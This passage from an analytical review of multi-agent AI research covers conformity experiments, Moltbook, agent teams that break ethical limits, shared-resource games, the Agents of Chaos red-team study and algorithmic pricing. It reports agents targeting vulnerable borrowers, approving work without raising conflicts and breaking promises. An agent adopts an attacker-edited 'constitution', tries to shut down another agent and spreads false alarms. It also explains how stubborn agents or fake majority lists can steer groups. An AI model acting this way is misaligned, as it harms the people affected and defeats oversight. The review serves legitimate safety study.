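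The catalogues also share examples and contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of reports suggests. Hammond and colleagues and Darius and colleagues both discuss the 2010 flash crash, collusion by pricing software and the same experiment on shared resources. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, also led the chapter on emergent agency in the Hammond catalogue.

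The catalogues are therefore good evidence that particular mechanisms exist, at least where they cite an experiment or a historical event, but poor evidence of how often those mechanisms will cause harm. Estimating that would require knowing how many groups of agents are running and how many of them fail. An organisation can partly estimate this for its own agents by following the 2025 advice of Reid and colleagues to start with simulations and then expose the system to real consequences in stages. This is much harder on the open internet, because nobody can put everyone's agents through the same test before they interact.

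## Experiments on conformity in large groups of agents

In a laboratory, researchers can give every agent the same test, restart it and change one condition at a time. In three recent experiments, groups of language-model agents came to agree without a leader, just by responding to one another's choices. This is one way agents could end up in control together without a central controller.

### Pairs of agents that settle on a name

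*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes an experiment in which agents play a naming game. A program repeatedly picks two agents at random, usually from a group of 24, and each chooses one of ten letters as a "name". If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. An agent remembers only its last five games. Each agent is instructed to maximise its own points, and its prompt doesn't mention a group, so it has a reason to match its current partner but not to seek agreement across the group.

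Groups built on each of the four models tested still settled on a single letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 15 rounds, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly. With only two letters to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after matching their partner and switched 97.3% of the time after failing to match. A letter that gets slightly ahead by luck therefore wins more matches, which makes it even more common.

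All the letters are equally useful, so each should win equally often, but some won far more than others. Sometimes this was because individual agents already preferred a letter. When agents could use the whole alphabet, single agents strongly preferred A, and groups always chose it.

Groups could also develop a preference that their members didn't start with. Asked 10,000 times to choose between Q and M with no memory of earlier games, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with a coin flip. By its third game, the figure was 56.3%. The model responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Mixed experiences therefore pushed agents towards M, which made M the safer choice for the others.

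An auditor who tested only new agents would miss this bias. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* by recording how four models respond to every possible memory of up to five games (1,365 memories when there are two words), then using these records to simulate groups of any size. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", but they settled on "African" 60% of the time in groups of three, 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100 and practically always in groups of 1,000. Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay" on their own, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

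Chance decides the result in a small group, but its effects average out as the group grows, so a slight bias in the agents' reactions decides the result in a large one. The direction of the bias depends on the model. Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his". Flint and colleagues call this collective misalignment, meaning only that the group departs from its members' preferences, not that it conflicts with human values. Their method also shows that testing single agents can be useful if the tester gives them the histories they would have in a group.

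Flint Ashery and colleagues also looked for the tipping point, the share of a group that must be committed to a different choice before the rest follow. They started with groups that already agreed on one of two names, and added agents that always used the other. The tipping point was about 25% in earlier experiments with people, but ranged from 2% to 67% among the language models. In a group of 48 Llama 3 agents, 2% is one agent. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker of the two names without any committed agents. A company that runs a group of agents therefore can't assume it is safe just because outsiders control less than a quarter of them.

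These agents earned points for matching and lost nothing by switching letters, so the results might reflect the scoring more than conformity.

### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

The experiment in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) awards no points. Half the agents start with opinion "k" and half with opinion "z". A program picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of all the others with their current opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The prompt calls the others the agent's "friends" but gives no reason to agree with them. The agent has no memory and doesn't see its own previous answer. The program also swaps the two labels at random so that a bias toward one letter can't decide the result.

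In groups of 50, agents based on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, after each agent had answered about ten times. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo groups never did.

The mathematics comes from physics. Let m be the average opinion, which is 1 if everyone supports the first option, –1 if everyone supports the second and 0 if the group is evenly split. The chance that the next agent chooses the first option is then

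P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from –1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is 0, every choice is a coin flip. Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the rest.

Suppose that β is 2 and 60% of a group support k, so m is 0.2. The next agent chooses k with a probability of 69%, which is higher than 60%, so the majority tends to grow. Once it reaches 69%, the next agent's probability is about 82%, and the group ends up with near 98% support for k. When β is below 1, the majority tends to shrink instead. If β were 0.5, for example, the same 60% majority would give the next agent only a 55% chance of choosing k, and the group would move toward an even split.

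In a University of Konstanz press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* (AlphaGalileo), De Marzo says that every model tested followed this law. But according to the 2025 preprint, GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception and to some extent went against small majorities.

De Marzo and colleagues also found a limit on the size of a group that can become unanimous. In a group that already agrees, each agent still has a chance of about e<sup>–2β</sup> of picking the other option. A group of N agents therefore has about N × e<sup>–2β</sup> dissenters at any time, and is rarely unanimous if that number is much above one, so the limit is roughly N = e<sup>2β</sup>. With a β of 2, a group of 30 agents has about half a dissenter on average, so it often agrees completely, but a group of 1,000 has about 18.

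For most models, β also fell as the group grew, which lowered the limit further. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. De Marzo and colleagues compare these figures with Dunbar's number, a debated estimate that people can maintain stable relationships with roughly 150 to 300 others. The comparison is loose, because reading a list of 1,000 letters is not much like knowing 1,000 people. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, points out that people also coordinate through language, institutions and shared goals. De Marzo told her that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

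The limit matters less for collective control than it seems to, because it is based on unanimity, which is a very strict standard. A group of 1,000 agents with a β of 2 fails to coordinate by this standard, even though about 98% of its members agree. If those agents were approving loans, the other 2% would make little difference to applicants. A group loses its majority altogether only when β falls below 1, which happened with some of the weaker models as their groups grew.

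### How a group gets stuck on the answer its members like less

Agreeing on a meaningless letter is harmless and often useful. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (May 2026) replaced the letters with opinions that the models have leanings on. They tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini and a Gemini 2.5 model, on 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, such as "gun control" and "gun rights", but a few were trivial, such as "cats" and "dogs". The groups usually had 50 agents, and each agent again saw a list of the others' opinions before choosing.

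The formula needs one more term, h, for the agents' own leaning:

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Apart from random fluctuations, the group stops changing when agents responding to the average opinion m produce that same average, so m = tanh[β(m + h)]. With β = 3 and h = ⅓, this becomes m = tanh(3m + 1), and an agent that sees an evenly split group gives its preferred answer 88% of the time. The table shows what happens when the group isn't evenly split.

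| Share of the group now giving the preferred answer | Chance that the next agent gives it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 23.5% | 23.5% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 2.4% | 2.4% |

When 30% of the agents give the preferred answer, the next agent's chance of giving it is above 30%, so the share tends to rise until nearly everyone gives it. When the share starts at 20%, it tends to fall, and the group settles on the opposite answer with only about 2% dissenting. The tipping point is 23.5%. Every agent has the same leaning in both cases, and only the starting share differs.

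A stronger leaning can remove this trap. A group can get stuck only if β is greater than 1 and h, ignoring its sign, is less than

√(1 – 1/β) – (1/β) artanh √(1 – 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 3, the limit is about 0.43. An agent with a leaning that strong would give its preferred answer to an evenly split group 93% of the time. So even a 90% preference wouldn't protect the group.

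Real models behaved much like this. Groups of 50 agents based on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, reliably settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When only 15 agents started with self-identification, some runs ended on each answer. When only 5 did, nearly every run ended on biological sex classification. Groups choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" settled on renewable energy from every starting point, because the agents' leaning towards it was too strong for an initial majority to overcome. Groups based on Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, didn't get stuck on either answer to the gender question.

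For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck, compared with about 60% for Gemini and 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the formula on 20 pairs for each model, starting groups with 95% of the agents on the less-preferred side. The formula correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed stuck from those where they recovered.

### Agents that push and then leave

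In the same study, De Marzo and colleagues tested whether temporary pressure could permanently change a group's answer. They added "stubborn" agents, which never change their answer, and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents changed the answer of a group of 50 regular agents, and the group kept the new answer after the stubborn agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

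With β = 3 and h = ⅓, the equations imply that it would take about 40 stubborn agents to push a group of 50 off its preferred answer, but only about three to push it back. This example is less alarming than the abstract's warning that "small numbers" of adversarial agents can cause irreversible shifts. For some opinion pairs, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough, but the agents had little preference between the two opinions in those pairs. An operator who noticed the change could also reverse it using stubborn agents.

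The removal test for a central controller gives an odd result here, because somebody chose the outcome but nobody is needed to maintain it. The stubborn agents' instructions specify the outcome, which persists after those agents leave, even though nobody directs the ones that remain. An investigator who arrived at that point would find 50 ordinary agents that agree with one another and no controller to switch off.

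An attacker may not need any agents, because each regular agent responds to a list, and a false list would work as well as a real one. De Marzo and colleagues suggest that somebody could manipulate a single agent by inventing a majority for it to join.

### How much of this is really conformity

The word "misalignment" in the title overstates the result. It means that the group supports the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, which is harmless when the options are "pizza" and "pasta". Nobody first showed that the agents were fully aligned with human values. De Marzo and colleagues write that each agent would behave well if questioned alone, but the 88% in the example is the response to an evenly split list, and they don't report asking agents without a list.

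The agents had no memory and didn't see their own last answer, so they didn't abandon a position in the way a person does. Each reply was a fresh response to a list of others' views. The agents had to choose one of two options, without giving a reason or answering "it depends". The researchers also turned reasoning off, or down to its minimum, in the models that can reason before they answer. When a prompt contains little except a list of what others chose, following the list may be the most sensible guess about what the user wants. The overall pattern held when the prompt was reworded in five ways, but the strength of both the majority force and the leanings changed, so a group given the same opinion pair could get stuck under one wording and recover under another.

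More capable models may conform more. In the experiment with meaningless letters, they generally had a higher β. The later study compared larger and smaller versions within three model families and found the same tendency, though it was strong in only one. It also tested groups of up to 500 agents and found that β held steady or rose slightly as groups grew, unlike in the earlier experiment. The limit on group size may therefore apply mainly to older models.

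By contrast, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews an experiment by Weng and colleagues in which all eleven models conformed to their peers, but the larger ones were more independent. The type of question may explain the difference. Weng and colleagues gave the models correct and then incorrect guidance, so a better model could rely on its own knowledge, which doesn't help in choosing between k and z. However, knowledge doesn't always prevent a model from being misled. The same review mentions a finding by Qu and colleagues that wrong peers do more to mislead a model than right peers do to correct it.

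All three experiments also used groups in which every agent ran on the same model. A mixed group might agree less easily, since its members would react differently to the same list. But mixing models might not make agreement much harder on political opinions, because most pairs of models in De Marzo and colleagues' study leaned in broadly the same direction.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is the natural place to look for conformity outside the laboratory. It resembles Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in topic-based communities, but people are only supposed to watch. Meta bought it in March, according to a Reuters report listed in *Form Without Function* (2026). Within days of the opening, agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and started inventing a private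 language.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found almost no sign that agents on Moltbook grew more alike, although they should have if agents conform as readily as the experiments suggest. The researchers divided each agent's posts into blocks of ten and checked whether the next block was closer in meaning to the agent's most popular posts or its least popular ones. It was no closer to the popular posts than it would have been if the votes had been random. They also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards, and found no measurable difference. The most influential agents changed from day to day, and when the researchers posted questions about who the influential users were, the answers didn't converge.

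Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, studied the activity of 148,000 agents in the first month and reached a different conclusion. Of the 9,214 agents they could test, 71% wrote posts that were further from the interests in their profiles after their most upvoted post. Hostility also seemed to spread. Among comments under hostile opening posts, 13.7% were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other opening posts. Agents also objected when a craze for trading tokens flooded the site. Of 886 posts about the craze in unrelated communities, 305 were complaints.

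The evidence on upvotes is weak. Agents drifted from their profiles over time regardless of upvotes, and Feng and colleagues, unlike Li and colleagues, don't compare the drift with what random votes would produce. The token craze may also account for some of the drift, because an agent that joined in would seem to have lost interest in its usual subjects. The craze produced 57% of all posts in the data and 96% of those on 9 February. It was the closest thing to mass conformity on Moltbook, but owners who wanted tokens could have told their agents to post.

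The spread of hostility is more plausible, though the subject of a hostile post may itself provoke arguments. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026), another Moltbook study, cautions that reply links show association, not causal intent. Both sets of results can be right, because an agent can answer rudeness with rudeness and then return to its usual posts. Li and colleagues' method compares the general meaning of posts, so it might also miss an agent that changed sides on the same subject.

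### How much of Moltbook was human

Both studies treat the accounts as AI agents acting for themselves, but many were probably taking instructions from people. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 each. 404 Media found that the site's exposed database let people post as any agent.

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous from human-influenced activity by timing. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. An owner who tells it to post immediately breaks that rhythm. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that posts about every four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores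 0.25. Li classified scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% seemed autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between. A 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook after a security breach provided a test of this classification, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, as expected if their owners were paying attention.

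The percentages are rough, because an unreliable server could make an autonomous agent look human, and an agent with perfectly regular timing might be following detailed orders from its owner. Signs of human involvement in the text of the posts, such as advertising, also didn't match the timing. But other evidence points to heavy human involvement. Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments, often within a second of one another. Ning Li traced six phenomena that had made headlines, and none of them clearly began with an autonomous agent.

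This makes the studies of influence harder to interpret. If more than half of the active agents were posting because someone told them to, their indifference to votes may partly reflect that of their owners. A better test would repeat Li and colleagues' analysis using only the agents with regular timing.

Moltbook doesn't refute the laboratory results, because its agents were in a very different position. In the opinion experiments, each agent saw every other agent's choice and had to make its own. On Moltbook, 66% of posts in Feng and colleagues' data received no comments, and no agent had to take a side. Bringing many agents together is evidently not enough to make them agree. They may also need to see what the others have chosen, for example through a popularity count. Many websites already show such a count, and *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*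 studies groups in which each agent's recommendation adds to the count that later agents see.

### Agreement and power over people

None of the agents in the three experiments had power over anyone, so no law changed when a group of 50 settled on "biological sex classification". The same conformity could matter a lot in a welfare system like the one Darius and colleagues imagine, where agents adopt one another's ratings of claimants. But this is an extrapolation, and officials might notice a run of strange decisions and step in.

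Agents could also influence people by outnumbering them in a discussion. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and agents worked towards a shared description in groups with different proportions of agents. People were less willing to adopt a partner's wording if they thought the partner was an AI, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group.

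## Experiments on teams of agents and shared resources

The agents in the conformity experiments only had to choose an answer. Companies usually group agents to get work done, so the agents split up a job, check one another's results or share resources. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether a team of agents keeps to ethical limits as well as a single agent running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested Anthropic's own models.

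### Twelve jobs with a conflict built in

Each of the 12 tasks sets a business goal against an ethical limit. Ten are consulting jobs that Shen and colleagues based on cases where a US federal agency took action against wrongdoing. In one, a bank wants 25% more profit from consumer lending. It mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minorities who pay late fees and keep refinancing. This task is based on the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims of lending discrimination.

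The consulting teams consist of managers, specialists and interns who email one another, and a communication director who writes the final proposal. The single agent gets the same request, a list of the roles and an instruction to simulate a discussion between them. Seven AI models then grade each proposal twice, once as a sceptical client would and once for alignment. The alignment grade uses a checklist adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave, so "aligned" here means following that document.

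The other two tasks are software projects in which a project manager divides the work into tickets, and coding agents write the parts and approve one another's work. In one project, the software recommends 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories tend to attract more views. In the other, it decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. Shen and colleagues scored the projects by running the code and counting the false articles it recommended or the sepsis cases it missed.

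The table shows the teams' average scores minus the single agents' average scores, on scales from 0 to 100, for two versions of Claude Opus.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +55.0 | –48.3 | +6.2 | –4.5 |
| News | +8.7 | –14.2 | +9.8 | –14.2 |
| Sepsis | +16.3 | –15.4 | +1.3 | –0.7 |

With Opus 4.1, the teams got better business results than the single agent but behaved worse on all three kinds of task. In Shen and colleagues' example from the bank task, the single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested financial education and clearer fees instead. The team proposed looking for customers in zip codes with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing paperwork to defend the practice to regulators.

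Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal gets a high ethics score. But leaving out the refusals only reduced the consulting gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams also scored single agents higher, with an average of 72 compared with 38 for teams. Only one person rated each proposal, so agreement between raters can't be measured.

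With Opus 4.5, the gap between teams and single agents nearly closed for consulting and sepsis but not for news. In consulting, the teams' ethics scores rose by about 50 points from the older model to Opus 4.5, while the single agents' scores rose by less than 7. A developer who tested only single agents would have missed the teams' low scores with the older model and most of the improvement with the newer one.

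OpenAI's models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send their emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues claim only that the gap exists for some models in some realistic situations. This limited claim seems right, especially since they designed the tasks so that profit and ethics would conflict, and both versions of Opus are now more than a year old.

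### How a 5% limit disappeared

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two main causes. First, members who work on a narrow part of a job drop limits that apply to the whole. Second, members who do notice a problem fail to correct the others. One run of the news task with Opus 4.1 shows how a limit can get lost:

1. The instructions asked for at least 5 million views, with misinformation below 5%. That allows two false articles out of 50.
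2. The team divided the work, and different agents wrote the documentation and the ranking code.
3. The documentation kept the aim of minimising misinformation but gave the target as below 20%, which allows nine false articles.
4. The ranking code gave each article a score of 0.7 times its misinformation score plus 0.3 times the confidence score, and put the highest scores first.
5. The system recommended 44 false articles out of 50.

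If both scores run from 0 to 1, an article that is certainly false gets 1.0 and one that is certainly true gets 0.3, so the code did the opposite of what the documentation described. A single agent given the same task multiplied each article's expected appeal by 1 minus 0.7 times its misinformation risk, so a certainly false article needed more than three times the appeal of a certainly true one to rank above it. The single agent still recommended ten false articles, which also broke the 5% limit. Its list got 2.7 million views, and the team's got 4.1 million.

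The team's formula doesn't include views, which suggests that the team wasn't sacrificing truth for clicks. The extra views came from the data, in which false stories are more popular. The formula would make sense as a queue for fact-checkers, who want to see the most suspicious articles first, so the coder may have misunderstood what the ranking was for. Shen and colleagues accept that incompetence can cause this kind of failure. The effect on readers would be the same whether the failure was deliberate or a mistake, and nobody on the team compared the code with the documentation.

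Other runs fit the second cause better. In one, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. That agent had written a more balanced ranking method, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the work.

In the consulting teams, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, mostly didn't. The narrow specialists ignored the worried emails and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. This is the most relevant finding for collective control. A team can work around an objecting member without anybody deciding that it should, so one scrupulous agent is not a safeguard.

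These teams aren't good examples of groups without a central controller, though. The software teams had a project manager, and every consulting team had a communication director who wrote the result, so each team had one member whom a person could have stopped. Shen and colleagues also tried 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and the structure made little difference to the scores, so the trouble probably doesn't come from bad leadership.

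### Sharing a lake

Unlike members of a team, agents that share only a resource have no common goal, so each can do its own job and still harm the others. The usual test is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Agents play fishermen on one lake. Each month they all decide how much to catch, and then they talk. The remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity. The game lasts 12 months unless the fish run out first.

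Suppose the lake holds 100 tonnes of fish. Five agents can catch 10 tonnes each every month, because the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. If they catch 12 tonnes each, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and in the third month they empty the lake. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the groups tested in 2024 failed to preserve the fish.

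Newer results look better, though better models may not be the reason. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four equal agents share a pool of money that refills like the lake. For five of the six models in the main results, including GPT-5, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in every run. But GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, did as well as GPT-5, and agents had little to gain from greed. An agent that took $3 earned 1 point, but if it left the money in the pool, it and each of the other three earned 0.75 points.

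Borah then gave one agent more power. A "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, and the pool survived in at most 40% of runs for four of the six models. A "king" could also take everything left. With a king, GPT-5's pool collapsed in every run, and only GPT-4o's always survived. The agents had managed the pool well as equals, so these failures evidently did not come from the lack of a central controller.

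Preserving a shared resource is harder when it is scarce. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four copies of one model share an energy reserve for 24 rounds without communicating. They told each agent to keep its own electricity on throughout the run and warned that heavy use could shrink the reserve, but didn't ask the agents to protect it. Together the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round. When the reserve could replace at least that much each round, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved it. When it could replace at most 9.17, all three took too much, and the reserve was on average 39% to 58% below the level at which it refills fastest, depending on the model.

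The agents could have avoided this by switching off some appliances or contributing more of their spare daytime power. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even selfish users would preserve the reserve if they gave each round 95% as much weight as the one before it. At 90%, selfish users would run it down, as the agents did. An outcome ten rounds away counts for 60% as much as an immediate one at the 95% weighting, and 35% as much at the 90% weighting.

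Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this a system-level alignment failure because individually harmless requests added up to damage. That is fair, but the agents also failed at their own goal of keeping the power on for the whole run. Part of the failure may therefore be due to each agent's short-sightedness rather than how the group interacts.

### When agents can talk or pass laws

If agents can't talk, the way they reason makes a large difference to the group's results. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without letting the agents talk. Groups scored 207 on GovSim's measure of total gain when each agent tried to predict what the others would do, and 400 when each agent worked out a division of labour from its role and the situation they could all see. Copies of one model tend to make the same prediction about one another and react to it in the same way,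 so they end up competing for the same thing.

Talking can help, at least in other games. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents chose whether to attack one another, and public messages reduced conflict. For example, GPT-5 proposed rules, and GPT-5 Mini kept repeating its pledges. But some agents used public messages to argue for an attack.

Agents also break their promises, though not always out of greed. In a fishing game described in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent announced that it would catch nothing, then took five fish after seeing that the others had caught none. Its catch was still within the lake's safe limit of nine. Another time, it announced two fish but took none because it didn't trust the others' figures and was concerned that the lake would collapse.

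Binding laws would avoid the problem of broken promises. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents could write laws for a GovSim lake as short computer programs, test them on a copy of the lake and pass them by majority vote. A law could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member, and it stayed in force in later rounds. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with 40 runs in each condition.

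When fish were plentiful, 21 of 40 groups that could only talk got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 30 of 40 groups that could also pass laws. After correction for the six such comparisons Rehm made, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). When the lake had just enough fish for the whole game, 2 of 40 groups succeeded in each condition. When it could no longer feed everyone, one group succeeded with laws and none without.

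In this last setting, the lake could eventually feed only four of the five agents, so a group without savings had to expel somebody or let somebody starve. Rehm's count of successes includes groups that expelled members. Across all the settings, agents often proposed laws to expel a member, but they passed only 1.6% of those whose preview named that member. Letting one agent pass laws alone didn't clearly help (6 successes out of 40). A starting fund of 100 units worked better. Eleven groups avoided starvation, and ten of those kept all five members.

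Rehm also put one expulsion law to a vote in different forms. Agents voted for it 8% of the time when the preview named the agent who would have to leave, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later round. Showing them the full program didn't close the gap. This matters more for collective control than the survival figures do, because the agents were deciding who could have food, and their decision depended heavily on how the ballot presented the law. Such a law would also stay in force even if no one remembered what was in it.

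### Two weeks with email and chat accounts

Games like these have fixed rules and a few possible moves. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents much more freedom, with email, chat and control of their own virtual computers. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the failures involved one agent and one person, but a few arose from interactions between agents.

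In the longest exchange, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a new question. Neither agent had any reason to stop, and they continued for at least nine days. In that time they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a program to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. Nobody had asked for a protocol, though the researcher's opening question was about coordination. The waste was small, since the exchange used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), roughly the length of a short novel.

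An earlier loop had seemed more alarming, and the agents' owner panicked and shut Flux down. The owner then found out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. As on Moltbook, a human was behind what had looked like agents organising themselves.

Bad instructions also passed from one agent to another. A researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" kept in an online file that the researcher could edit, then added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash emailed Flux to try to make it shut down. Ash also sent the constitution to a third agent, Jarvis, without being told to. One corrupted agent could corrupt others this way, much as a single watchbird's new definition reached all the rest. But Shapira and colleagues document only that Ash shared the rules, not that Jarvis followed them.

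Accusations also spread. After Ash wrote online about deleting a confidential email, an agent from outside the study put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. After the two-week study ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner made up an emergency about a dangerous man and told Ash to warn everyone. Ash emailed all its contacts, and within minutes people were asking about the message. Ash would also have posted the warning on Moltbook if the site hadn't suspended its account for an unrelated reason.

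People triggered nearly all of these failures, and Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely took the initiative. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so their cases show that such failures can happen but not how often. The same channels could also carry useful warnings. In one case, an agent told another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy.

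### Whether the agents were aligned to begin with

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, a position paper published in November, Großmann (2026) points out a weakness in several studies of groups, including Shen and colleagues' study and one of the conformity experiments. The studies define alignment differently. For Shen and colleagues, an aligned agent follows Claude's constitution, while in the conformity experiment it follows its own default opinion. None of the studies shows that its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so a group might go wrong simply because its members were already flawed.

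Suppose an agent working alone breaks a limit in 2% of its jobs. If eight such agents each do one part of a project, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will break the limit in about 15% of projects. The team would look much less aligned than a single agent, even if its members never exchanged a message.

This objection rules out the strongest interpretation of the results, that perfectly aligned agents formed a misaligned group. It does much less to weaken the case for testing teams as well as individual agents. No developer has a perfectly aligned model, and the results for Opus 4.1 show that a model can do well alone and badly in a team. Großmann agrees that safety training doesn't necessarily lead to good behaviour in groups, which is enough to justify testing them.

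A better test would start by writing down one standard for both the members and the group. Großmann argues that the standard has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise people can call any bad outcome "unintended" and count it as misalignment.

The researchers would then test each member alone on the part it will do in the team. Shen and colleagues gave the single agent the whole news project, so its result doesn't show what the agent that wrote the ranking code would have done alone. If an agent working alone received the same ticket and wrote the same backwards formula, the fault would lie in the ticket or the coder, not the interaction. Repeating the project with the 5% limit written on every ticket would show how much of the damage came from dividing up the work. The test should also include an equal number of agents that do their parts without communicating, because having more agents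 creates more chances for a mistake.

Even this would test only whether a group misbehaves, not whether it gains lasting control over people. To test for lasting control, an experiment would have to continue after the first failure and measure whether the people affected could notice, challenge and undo it. Großmann describes a proposal by Truong and colleagues to check whether rules, monitoring and sanctions stop agents from overusing shared computing power, and whether the system recovers when these measures fail. In the experiments so far, nobody's livelihood depended on the lake or the energy reserve, and no reader had to rely on the 50 recommended articles.

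## Pricing and trading software in real markets

Narrow programs already set prices in real markets. Airlines and hotels have used pricing software for decades, and by 2015 more than a third of the sellers of some 1,600 popular products on Amazon had automated their prices. A pricing program usually has a single goal, its owner's profit, and can only change prices, but several such programs can keep prices high across a whole market.

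### High prices without an agreement

Tacit collusion means that sellers hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Either could win customers for a day by undercutting the other. But if each expects the other to match the cut at once and stay cheap for a week, neither cuts, and drivers pay as much as if the owners had secretly agreed on a price. Competition law in most countries prohibits such agreements but not high prices themselves, so owners who only watch each other's signs have usually done nothing illegal.

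High prices don't prove tacit collusion, because a seller may overcharge by mistake. Economists look for a pattern of reward and punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable. They often measure the result with the profit gain:

profit gain = (observed profit – competitive profit) / (monopoly profit – competitive profit)

Suppose sellers would earn 100 under competition and 160 if a monopolist ran them all. If they actually earn 148, the profit gain is 48/60, or 0.8, which means they have captured 80% of the extra profit a perfect cartel could have made.

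### How a program learns not to undercut

*Institutional AI* (2026) traces research on sellers run by software back to 1999. Most later work builds on an experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In it, two simulated sellers competed using Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error.

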